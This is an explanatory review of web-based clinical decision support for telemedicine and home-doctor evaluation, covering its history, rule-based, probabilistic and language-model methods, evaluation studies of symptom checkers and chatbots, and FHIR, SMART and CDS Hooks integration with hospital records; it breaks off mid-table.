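# Web-based clinical decision support for telemedicine and home-doctor evaluation: safety, links to hospital records, regulation and liability

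## What these tools are and how a case passes through them

Web-based clinical decision support is online software that uses a patient's information to propose or inform a decision about their care. Its output can be a list of possible diagnoses, an assessment of how urgently the patient needs care, or a suggested treatment. Some of these tools apply fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Others calculate a patient's risk from data on earlier patients. The newest use large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text. These models can hold a conversation and write notes.

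In telemedicine, a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other qualified professional) treats a patient remotely by video, telephone or text. It does not require decision support, which can also be used in person, as when a doctor sees a drug warning with the patient in the room. Home-doctor evaluation is the assessment of a patient at home by a clinician who works remotely or visits. Software becomes involved when the patient first describes the illness online and the clinician starts from a summary of that description.

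A hospital information system is the linked software a hospital uses to run its records, laboratory, pharmacy, orders and billing. A main part of it is the electronic health record, the patient's digital clinical file, which holds diagnoses, drugs, allergies, test results and letters. A decision-support tool may draw on this record directly, or it may stand alone, in which case someone has to type in everything it needs. *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems* uses the same division. Clinicians now commonly encounter such tools inside the record software, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020).

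### One case from start to finish

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman has had a cough and a fever for four days. In the evening she logs in to her hospital's website and answers questions about how long she has been ill, whether she is short of breath and whether her chest hurts. Each answer determines the next question, so if she reports breathlessness, the software asks about climbing stairs and lying flat. She may misunderstand a question or leave out the most important symptom, and the software may never ask about it.

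The tool then requests data from her health record, typically through a shared standard such as FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). The record lists warfarin, a drug against blood clots, and a past allergic reaction to penicillin. The allergy limits which antibiotics she can take, and some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin and can cause bleeding. But the record may be out of date, or the software may treat an empty allergy field as proof that she has no allergies.

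The tool uses her answers and the record to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain her symptoms. Here the list includes pneumonia, bronchitis and, lower down, heart failure. The tool also proposes a triage level, meaning how urgently she needs care and where. In her case, it is a same-day conversation with a clinician. The list may omit the right condition, or the triage level may be too low, an error clinicians call under-triage.

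A doctor in another town reads the summary and calls her by video. He watches her breathe, asks her to take her temperature and notices that she stops for air mid-sentence. Since he cannot listen to her lungs, he sends a colleague to her house. The colleague hears crackling on one side. A video examination can miss signs that a doctor would find with a stethoscope or by touch.

The remote doctor now has to decide. He agrees that pneumonia is likely, picks an antibiotic that suits both the allergy and the warfarin, and orders a blood test to check her clotting. He might instead accept the tool's first suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

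The last step is to add the diagnosis, prescription, test order and follow-up call date to her record. If that fails, her usual doctor may never learn of the antibiotic, and the blood test result may go unread.

Real services shorten or rearrange this sequence. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a pilot in the NHS App, the patient app of England's public health service. Patients answered adaptive questions and sometimes added photos. A clinician reviewed the resulting summary, and the practice then replied by phone or text message. The routine did not include a video call or home visit.

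### Who uses the tool, and what it may do

Some tools are used by clinicians and others by patients, and many services involve both. Patients often cannot recognize and discard a poor suggestion as a clinician can, and they have to answer the tool's questions without training in which details matter. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a service for both patients and doctors at a primary care clinic in Boston. It used AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a conversational system from Google. Patients chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days before an urgent appointment. They saw possible diagnoses to raise with their doctor, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

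Tools also differ in what they may do. Some inform, gathering or arranging facts and leaving the conclusion to a person. Others recommend a diagnosis, a level of urgency or a treatment, which takes effect only if a person acts on it. Others act, carrying out the step themselves. This division matters most for safety because it determines whether a person can catch an error before it affects the patient. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* divides the functions more finely into alerting, interpreting, critiquing, assisting, diagnosing and managing. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* separates active prompts, which the user has to deal with before continuing, from passive ones that simply appear.

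Doctronic's chatbot, which renews prescriptions in the US state of Utah, is the clearest example of a tool that acts. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the steps. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about medicines and medical history, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it detects no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy; otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* permits renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs the patient is already prescribed.

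The same software can move from one class to another without any change to its code. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, a second company in Utah, to have a physician review each of its first 250 renewal requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, so at that stage the tool only recommends. After those 250 requests the tool acts, and a physician reviews the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy.

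The NHS App tool is harder to classify. In HTN's account, a clinician reviews the summary before the patient hears anything. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes two routes. The tool either directs patients to a service, such as a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice, or passes information to clinicians so that they can set priorities. On the first route, the recommendation goes straight to the patient. If the patient follows advice to stay at home, the decision has in effect been made without a clinician, even though the software only "recommended" it.

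### From INTERNIST-1 to language models

Diagnostic programs predate the web by two decades. AAPhelp, a 1971 system at Leeds University, was designed to automate the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain (*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*). The same year, at the University of Pittsburgh, Jack Myers, a physician famous for solving difficult cases, and the computer scientist Harry Pople began a broader project meant to cover all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, describes it in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010).

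Their first program reasoned from the mechanisms of disease. They abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. Its replacement, INTERNIST-1, relied on disease profiles, each a list of the findings that doctors had reported in patients with that disease. Myers included a finding only if two separate groups had observed it in their own patients. Each profile typically took two to four weeks of full-time work and required reading 50 to 250 journal articles. By Miller's count, the collection has taken about 50 person-years.

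When the team tested INTERNIST-1 on difficult published cases in 1982, it performed impressively but could not represent how severe a finding was or the order in which symptoms had appeared. Both limitations still matter for anyone designing an online interview. In appendicitis, pain can start around the navel, move to the lower right within hours and then bring fever. Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, can produce the same findings over a much longer period and in a different order. INTERNIST-1 received almost the same input for both, with the word "acute" in one and "chronic" in the other. Pople went on to design algorithms that could handle time and severity, but Myers did not want to take on the work of building the knowledge they needed. He and Miller instead moved the existing profiles to microcomputers as Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Miller concluded that such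 programs should support a clinician's diagnostic skill, not replace it, because diagnosis unfolds over time and a single match of findings to a disease name does not capture it.

DXplain, which the Massachusetts General Hospital released in 1986, let clinicians enter findings and receive ranked diagnoses remotely over a nationwide computer network. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* includes Isabel and DiagnosisPro among the later, web-based systems of this kind. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) noted that the commercial products had undergone little evaluation, and tested DXplain, QMR and two other programs on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written. Five years later, some programs could match experts, but according to the commentary *Diagnostic Support* (1999),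 no large one was widely used in internal medicine.

Many systems were also hard to access because they were proprietary and ran only on local networks. In response, Thomas, Dayton and Peterson put two much narrower tools on the open web (*Evaluation of Internet-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 1999). The first was for acute asthma. A clinician clicked through up to 12 signs, symptoms and measurements, and the program used the unweighted average of their scores as the severity of the attack. It then checked for risk factors for respiratory failure and recommended tests and treatment from the US national guideline. The second tool was for people with a positive tuberculosis skin test, who might need preventive drugs. The user went through branching web pages, entering the size of the skin reaction and then certain patient characteristics, and received guideline advice at the end.

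The tests used written cases. The asthma test had six, each with questions on severity, tests, treatment, response and where the patient should go next, and the score measured agreement with the guideline. Ten lung specialists who answered from their own practice scored 89.1%. Five cancer nurses without expertise in asthma scored 88.3% with the tool. Trainee doctors randomly assigned to the tool scored 91.6%, and those assigned to a printed guide scored 83.6%. In the tuberculosis test, trainees with the tool reached the guideline's recommendation in 92 of 96 answers, compared with 77 of 136 for those with a printed card.

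The comparison with paper is the stronger evidence, because random assignment makes it likely that the web format itself helped trainees follow the guideline. The evidence that nurses matched specialists is weaker. Answers were marked against the same guideline the tool contained, and the specialists lost marks partly because they ordered more tests and admitted more patients than it advised, which might not be an error with a real patient. Five nurses are also too few to establish equality, since the confidence interval around their score ran from 81% to 96%. The nurses did worse than the specialists at judging severity (86% against 93%), where the tool depended on the user's own assessment of the patient. Thomas and colleagues kept both tools separate from patient records, which avoided the problem of incompatible databases but meant that clinicians had to enter all the information themselves.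 They did not evaluate patient outcomes.

Public symptom checkers then gave patients direct access to this kind of software. The user enters symptoms on a website or in an app and receives possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both, often without a clinician's involvement. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do and what care they used after an AI self-assessment. In that study, patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately.

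Since INTERNIST-1, users had needed to pick findings from a list, and someone had needed to compile disease profiles by hand. Large language models let users write ordinary sentences instead and need no hand-compiled profiles. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra medical training. Its developers shaped the medical interview through instructions and a fixed series of phases. A language model's statement about a disease lacks the link to published reports that Myers had for each finding in a profile. In the Boston study, a physician watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it.

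### Who runs these services in 2026

In England the public health service is the main operator of these tools. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls the NHS App tool "My NHS GP". Its first trial, at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, a measure of access that doesn't show whether the advice was right. In July 2026 NHS England said that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028, and that patients could still contact their practice in the usual ways. Private suppliers also work through the app. Rapid Health's Smart Triage lets more than a million patients book appointments with their general practice at any hour, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026). The health service is also building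 NHS Online, a hospital without a physical site that will connect patients to specialists anywhere in England. It expects its first patients in 2027, according to Northern Care Alliance's *New NHS online hospital to give patients more control over their care* (2025).

American hospital groups tend to buy the software and use their own doctors. Tampa General Hospital in Florida will open a virtual primary care service in early 2027 with K Health, a company that already works with the Mayo Clinic, Mass General Brigham, Cedars-Sinai and Penn Medicine. K Health's AI will take the patient's history before the visit. The hospital's physicians will then see the patient online through a service connected to Epic, the hospital's record software, and refer anyone who needs a physical examination or laboratory test to the hospital's network (Shryock, 2026, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual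 primary care to close access gaps*). Atlantic Health has put another K Health product, PatientGPT, inside the MyChart patient portal, where it offers personalised guidance and a route to same-day virtual care (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). Teladoc, a telemedicine company, has added AI note-taking and camera-based monitoring of vital signs to the virtual care platform it sells to hospitals (Vaidya, 2026, *Teladoc unveils remote monitoring, ambient AI features*).

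Utah has gone further and waives some of its laws for companies that test AI in medical tasks. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the pilots included Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked it to halt the Doctronic programme, arguing that automatic prescription renewal could overlook side effects and drug interactions. The board's head told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that he and his colleagues had learned of the launch from the news. As of July, human doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Its executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts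 respond that it now falls under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration, a federal agency. *Who oversees digital health?* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that the agency regulates some of the software that diagnoses or treats disease.

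## How an online interview becomes a diagnosis or triage advice

Software can use if-then rules, probability calculations or a large language model to turn the answers of the woman in the invented case into a ranked list of conditions and triage advice. A product can combine these methods.

### If-then rules

A rule-based tool applies rules of the form "if the patient reports this, do that". Rules for emergencies usually come first. For example, if a patient with chest pain is also sweating or short of breath, the tool displays advice to call an ambulance and ends the interview. Otherwise the interview continues, and each answer determines the next question until the tool reaches a piece of advice. For the woman with the cough, a designer might have written a rule that anyone over 65 with a fever lasting more than three days should speak to a clinician that day.

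Anyone can read such rules, and the same answers always produce the same advice. A doctor who notices a bad recommendation can find and change the rule behind it. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. Someone aged 64 with the same illness falls on the other side of the cut-off. Several mild findings may together point to a serious disease even though none of them triggers a rule on its own. The tool also needs default advice for patients who match no rule. If the default is to rest at home, the tool will give that advice in any emergency its designers overlooked.

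### Probabilities and Bayes' rule

A probabilistic tool starts from how common each condition is among its users and revises that figure after every answer. Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, gives the size of the revision:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often people with the condition give that answer, divided by how often people without it do. Suppose the tool starts with a 5% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 19, and people with pneumonia report a fever three times as often as people without it. A "yes" to fever moves the odds to 3 to 19, or 14%. If the woman then reports breathlessness, which is twice as common among people with pneumonia, the odds become 6 to 19, or 24%. A "no" to either question has a ratio below one, so it lowers the odds.

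The tool repeats this for bronchitis, heart failure and every other condition it covers, and sorts the results into a differential diagnosis. It can also use these numbers to choose its next question, by calculating how much the possible answers to each remaining question would change the ranking and then asking the most informative one.

Simple multiplication works only if the answers are independent among people with the condition and among people without it. Fever and chills tend to occur together, so if a tool multiplies in both, it counts much of the same evidence twice and gives a result that is too certain. Designers can model the links between symptoms, but this takes more data.

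The starting figure matters a great deal. Take a tool that flags one disease with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the people who have the disease) and a specificity of 85% (it clears 85% of those who don't). Bayes' rule, written out for a flagged person, gives:

chance of disease = (sensitivity × share with disease) ÷ [(sensitivity × share with disease) + ((1 − specificity) × share without disease)]

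If 2% of users have the disease, the probability of disease after a positive finding is (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ [(0.90 × 0.02) + (0.15 × 0.98)] = 0.018 ÷ 0.165, or 11%. If 15% have it, the probability is 0.135 ÷ 0.2625, or 51%.

| Among 1,000 users | If 2% have the disease | If 15% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 18 | 135 |
| Ill and missed | 2 | 15 |
| Healthy but flagged | 147 | about 128 |
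| Chance that a flagged person is ill | 11% | 51% |
| Chance that a cleared person is ill | 0.2% | 2% |

The 15% might describe hospital patients, most of whom are there because someone already suspected a problem, and the 2% might describe the public at home. A developer who tunes the tool in the hospital finds that about half its alarms are right, but when people use the same software at home, roughly eight alarms in nine are false. If the tool has the hospital's 15% stored as its starting figure, it will show a 51% risk to home users whose real risk is 11%.

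Correcting the stored figure fixes the displayed risk, but the 147 healthy people still have answers that look like the disease. The developer can make the tool require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, which spares some of them a false alarm but misses more people who are ill. Sensitivity and specificity can change too. People at home are often at an earlier stage of an illness, with milder signs, so a tool that caught 90% of cases on the ward may catch fewer at home. The developer therefore has to remeasure all three figures among the people who will use the tool.

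### Language models

A large language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from its instructions and the conversation so far. To make it conduct a medical interview, developers have it keep notes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a version of Google's AMIE built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before each reply, the model rewrites a summary of what the patient has reported. It asks about the complaint, the history and other symptoms until it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

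From then on, the model also rewrites the differential at every turn. The summary and the differential both go into the instructions for its next question, which is meant to distinguish between the leading diagnoses. If pneumonia and heart failure are both on the list, for instance, it might ask the woman whether her ankles have swollen. It stops asking questions when its confidence in a diagnosis is high or it reaches another turn limit, then reads its summary back and asks for corrections. Brodeur and colleagues report that the version in the Boston clinic also kept a list of missing information.

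The model writes this running list as text, though it resembles the output of a probabilistic tool. Nothing guarantees that the order follows Bayes' rule, and no one has entered a figure for how common each disease is among the service's users. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot for advice and a confidence rating. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency a chatbot had underestimated.

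Adding triage rules to a language model made its output more consistent in one study. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working from a prompt with a version that also had the rules. Both assigned 10,030 hospital emergency cases to one of five levels of urgency, with level 1 the most urgent. When the team ran 40 cases 20 times each, the version with rules gave each case the same level every time, while the version without them gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average.

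Yet the version with rules under-triaged 29.8% of the 10,030 cases, compared with 13.1% for the version without them. Among level 1 patients, the version with rules put 45.1% two or more levels too low, compared with 1.9% for the version without rules, although that version put most of them one level too low. This result covers only one set of rules, and a better set might have helped. Still, it shows that a tool can be perfectly consistent and often wrong, so a developer who checks only for consistency will miss the problem.

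### Symptom checkers on written cases

Researchers have mostly tested tools meant for the public without having members of the public use them. In the first systematic audit, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free online symptom checkers on 45 written cases. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third ordinary medical care and a third only self-care. Two physicians decided the right action for each case, and a researcher typed the cases into the tools, as *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* explains.

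The tools of 2015 listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of attempts and among the top 20 in 58%, according to I.M. Matters (2015), a publication of the American College of Physicians. Their triage advice was right in 57% of attempts. The limbic, a medical news site, reports rates of 80% for emergencies, 55% for non-emergencies and 33% for self-care cases. The tools' mistakes were therefore mostly overcautious, such as sending people with colds to the doctor.

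In early 2020, a second team tested 22 apps on the same 45 cases and reported the results in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*. The median app gave the right advice in 55.8% of cases, compared with 59.1% five years earlier. Overall accuracy had changed little, but under-triage, the more dangerous error, made up a larger share of the mistakes. The tools made 2.8 over-triage errors for each under-triage error in 2015, but only 1.1 in 2020, when the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies.

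Most of the tools behind these numbers predate chatbots based on large language models, so the 34% is not a sound basis for judging a current tool. The audits also left out the patient's task of working out what to report. Researchers copied symptoms from finished cases, which already listed the relevant ones in medical order with the distractions removed. Newer software does not close that gap by itself.

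Evidence from patients with real symptoms accumulated slowly. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, noted that there was little evidence on direct use by patients with urgent conditions. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, still found only limited safety data from small samples. The favourable results of Cotte and colleagues are an exception, and Xi rates that evidence as "good", the second level on the site's scale.

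### Members of the public with a language model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well ordinary people assess medical scenarios with an LLM's help. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave them scenarios written by three doctors, such as a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

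When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned model picked the right action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

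The team closely read the transcripts of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users got narrow replies because they asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

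Even so, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. About a quarter of the potential accuracy was lost between the scenario and the chat, and a larger part between the chat and the user's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

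Tests without human participants did not reveal any of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they found different scenarios hard. A developer who tested a service only on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated its performance and misjudged which scenarios people find hard.

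The study has two limits. First, the participants were acting, for £2.25 each. People who are actually ill can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover, but they may also be frightened or confused, which makes a long reply harder to use. Second, all three models date from 2024, so the figures for how well they did without a user are out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but left open whether users would benefit. Much of the loss came from communication, so more medical knowledge alone would not necessarily reduce it, but a model that asks more questions and gives one clear instruction might.

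### Whether newer tools ask enough

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested how asking users more questions affects the accuracy of a chatbot's diagnoses. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five Gemini-based chatbots, assigned at random. One ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and was instructed only to stay on health topics, and the user led the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, two working from the standard questions that medical students learn and two choosing their own. The researchers counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the user later reported receiving from a clinician.

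The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Those that asked standard lists of questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The interviewing chatbots' higher accuracy supports the explanation that users leave things out because nobody asks. It also suggests that most consumer chatbots are poorly suited to this purpose by default, because they wait for the user to supply the facts.

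Breda and colleagues also report that the chatbots' lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians could not ask questions, so the comparison covers interpreting a transcript, not a whole consultation. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and the researchers had to rely on these self-reports. Even a correct list of conditions can leave a user unsure how soon to get help.

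General-purpose models remain weak on that last point. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models the patient's story in stages, across 269 test rounds. At each stage the right response was either to ask for more information or to advise self-care, a routine visit or urgent care.

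The models scored between 46.9 and 63.4 out of 100 when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, and between 31.2 and 50.4 without it. The score gives the four responses equal weight. When the right response was to ask a question first, the instructed models did so only 33.5% of the time and usually went straight to recommending care.

In one example from May 2026, a user asked GPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy and gave no other details. It told the user to sit down, then listed more than a dozen signs that would justify calling an ambulance, then common harmless causes. Its questions, the useful part, came last. A dizzy person has to read all of it and decide which part applies. The benchmark's exact scores deserve less trust than the overall pattern, because GPT-5.5 both helped to write the cases and classified the replies. A doctoral student in public health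 and a medical trainee checked the doubtful cases.

### Emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from 9 to 11 January, when their log listed the underlying model as a thinking version of gpt-5-mini. They wrote 60 cases and sent each in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, among other things. They told the service to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask questions.

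ChatGPT Health chose too low a triage level in 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies), a figure based on only two illnesses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced that the service may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. The level was too low in 28 of 32 replies about an asthma attack in a patient who was getting worse but could still speak in full sentences, and in 5 of 32 replies about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further set of textbook emergencies, covering stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, all 128 replies sent the patient to the emergency department.

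It also advised more care than necessary in 64.8% of its replies to cases that called for monitoring at home. That share was 34.4% when the message included measurements such as blood results and 95.3% when it did not. Most people at home have no blood results. Details with little bearing on the danger also changed its behaviour. For a person with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, it showed a notice offering crisis support in all 16 variants without measurements and in none of the 16 with them.

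OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continuously updates the model. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four case descriptions behind the 52%, these models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original message. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a letter.

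All the free-text "misses" were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring had to count as C, "within 24–48 hours". In 60% of free-text replies across all cases, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model did not have. For suspected ketoacidosis, the advice was to check blood sugar and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. A physician who reviewed a sample of replies judged most of them safe.

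The 52% and 17% figures do not show progress from one generation of models to the next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic variant of each case, and ChatGPT Health had missed just one of those four. They also did not test ChatGPT Health, which may behave differently from a model reached directly. Their work does undermine the use of 52% as a general error rate for health chatbots. The asthma case is harder to dismiss. When the message gave symptoms but no measurements, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 replies with the original wording, and in none of 12 when they answered freely. The reviewing physician doubted that this patient needed an emergency department, so the dispute is partly about what care the patient needed.

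Both studies scored a single reply, but a patient can write back. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive prepared answers. Such a test would show whether a model changes its advice when the blood sugar turns out to be high, but not whether a patient who has no meter and has read the whole message goes to the hospital.

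## How the tool reads from and writes to hospital records

The woman with the cough may forget to mention that she takes warfarin or once got a rash from penicillin, and no interview can establish how well her kidneys work. Her hospital's record may hold all of this. To use it, software from outside the hospital has to identify the patient, get permission, fetch the data, run its calculation, show the doctor the result and save his decision to the record.

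### FHIR resources

The FHIR standard divides a record into small units called resources. A Patient resource holds a name, date of birth and sex. An AllergyIntolerance resource describes one allergy, a MedicationRequest one prescription, and an Observation one measurement, such as a blood pressure or a laboratory result. Every resource has an identifier that other resources can refer to. The penicillin allergy is therefore linked to this woman's Patient resource rather than to a name that another patient might share.

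A program reads resources over the web, much as a browser fetches a page. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the standards organisation Health Level Seven, includes a request that in simplified form looks like this:

`Observation?patient=123&code=4548-4&_count=1`

The request is for one measurement from patient 123. The code 4548-4 stands for HbA1c, a blood test used in diabetes, and lets software recognise the test whatever name a hospital gives it. An order for amoxicillin has the code for that product, but a penicillin allergy is recorded under the code for penicillin, so a service that checks orders against allergies also needs a table listing amoxicillin as a penicillin. Hospitals also use different codes, so a link that works at one may need adjusting at another.

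### Opening an application from the record

SMART on FHIR is the standard way to open an outside application from a health record and give it limited access to the data. The hospital first registers the application, including the web addresses it will use. HL7's *SMART App Launch* then sets out the following sequence:

1. The doctor, already logged in and with the woman's chart open, clicks on the application. The record software opens the application's web page and passes it the address of the FHIR server and a code that stands for this session.
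2. The application sends the doctor's browser to the hospital's authorisation server, with the session code and a list of the permissions it needs.
3. The server applies the hospital's rules, sometimes asks the doctor to approve, and returns an authorisation code that usually expires within about a minute.
4. The application exchanges this code for an access token, a string of characters that it must present with every request. The woman's identifier can arrive with the token.
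5. The application fetches the resources it needs until the token expires.

The doctor does not have to search for the patient again or type her number, which removes one chance of opening the wrong file. He also never gives the application his password.

Each permission, or scope, specifies whose data the application can reach, which type of resource it can use, and what it may do with that resource. In HL7's *SMART App Launch* notation, `patient/Observation.rs` allows an application to read and search one patient's measurements, and `patient/Observation.cu` allows it to create and update them. A permission that begins with `user` covers every patient whose data the user can open. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* describes narrower permissions, such as one for laboratory results only. The server may grant less access than the application requested, and SMART can pass on only permissions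 that the user already has.

The standard does not make the application switch patients when the doctor opens another chart; that requires a separate standard, FHIRcast. A doctor doing back-to-back video visits could therefore have the previous patient's results on screen beside the next patient's chart. Always showing the patient's name and date of birth at the top of the application makes the mismatch easier to notice if the doctor looks.

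A user can also start a SMART application outside the record, for example from a phone, and then log in through the hospital's authorisation server, which determines which patient's data the application may read. Patients use this route when they want an app to collect their records.

### When the record calls the service

Someone has to remember to open a SMART application, but with CDS Hooks the record software automatically calls an outside service at set moments, known as hooks. The `patient-view` hook fires when a clinician opens a chart, `order-select` when they choose a drug or test, and `order-sign` when they are about to sign the order. Each service publishes a list of the hooks it responds to and the data it requires.

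The specification recommends a reply within about half a second, because a clinician may be waiting. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide, written for insurance checks, says that a record system may delay the signature until every service has replied. To save time, the record software can fetch the data in advance and send them with the call (prefetching). It can also send an access token that lets the service fetch the data itself. Some hospitals do both. The hospital and the supplier agree beforehand on the minimum data the service needs.

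If the service cannot obtain the data it requires, it must return an error instead of advice. In this format, the record software sends an empty value when a search finds nothing and leaves the field out when the search fails. If a developer treats both as "no allergies", the tool will report no allergies after a network fault, even though the patient may have some.

A tool that loads quickly may rely on outdated data. *Exploring a Clinically Friendly Web-Based Approach to Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, Phipps and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype decision-support tool for nerve pain that doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs opened from a menu in the record. Querying the full database directly would have taken much too long, so the prototype fetched current drugs live and took diagnoses and older prescriptions from a condensed copy that another program made each night.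 It loaded in 5 to 10 seconds, but a diagnosis entered that morning would not have been in the copy. Doctors could correct the list of diagnoses on screen, and the advice changed at once. HL7 lists advice based on outdated data as a safety risk of CDS Hooks.

Security depends on contracts as well as encryption. HL7 expects each hospital or record supplier to vet services and keep a list of those it approves. The service can also require a digitally signed message proving which hospital sent the request. These measures keep out impostors, but they don't show that an approved service gives good advice.

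### A warning during a video visit

Suppose that the doctor in the invented case, before he settles on a suitable antibiotic, drafts an order for amoxicillin-clavulanate during the video call and clicks to sign it. According to HL7's *CDS Hooks Library*, `order-sign` fires when the order is complete but still a draft, so the service receives the dose and route as well as the drug. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* uses this hook, together with `order-select`, to check for drugs that interact. The request might contain the following:

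| Field sent to the service | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| `hook` | order-sign |
| `hookInstance` | A unique identifier for this call |
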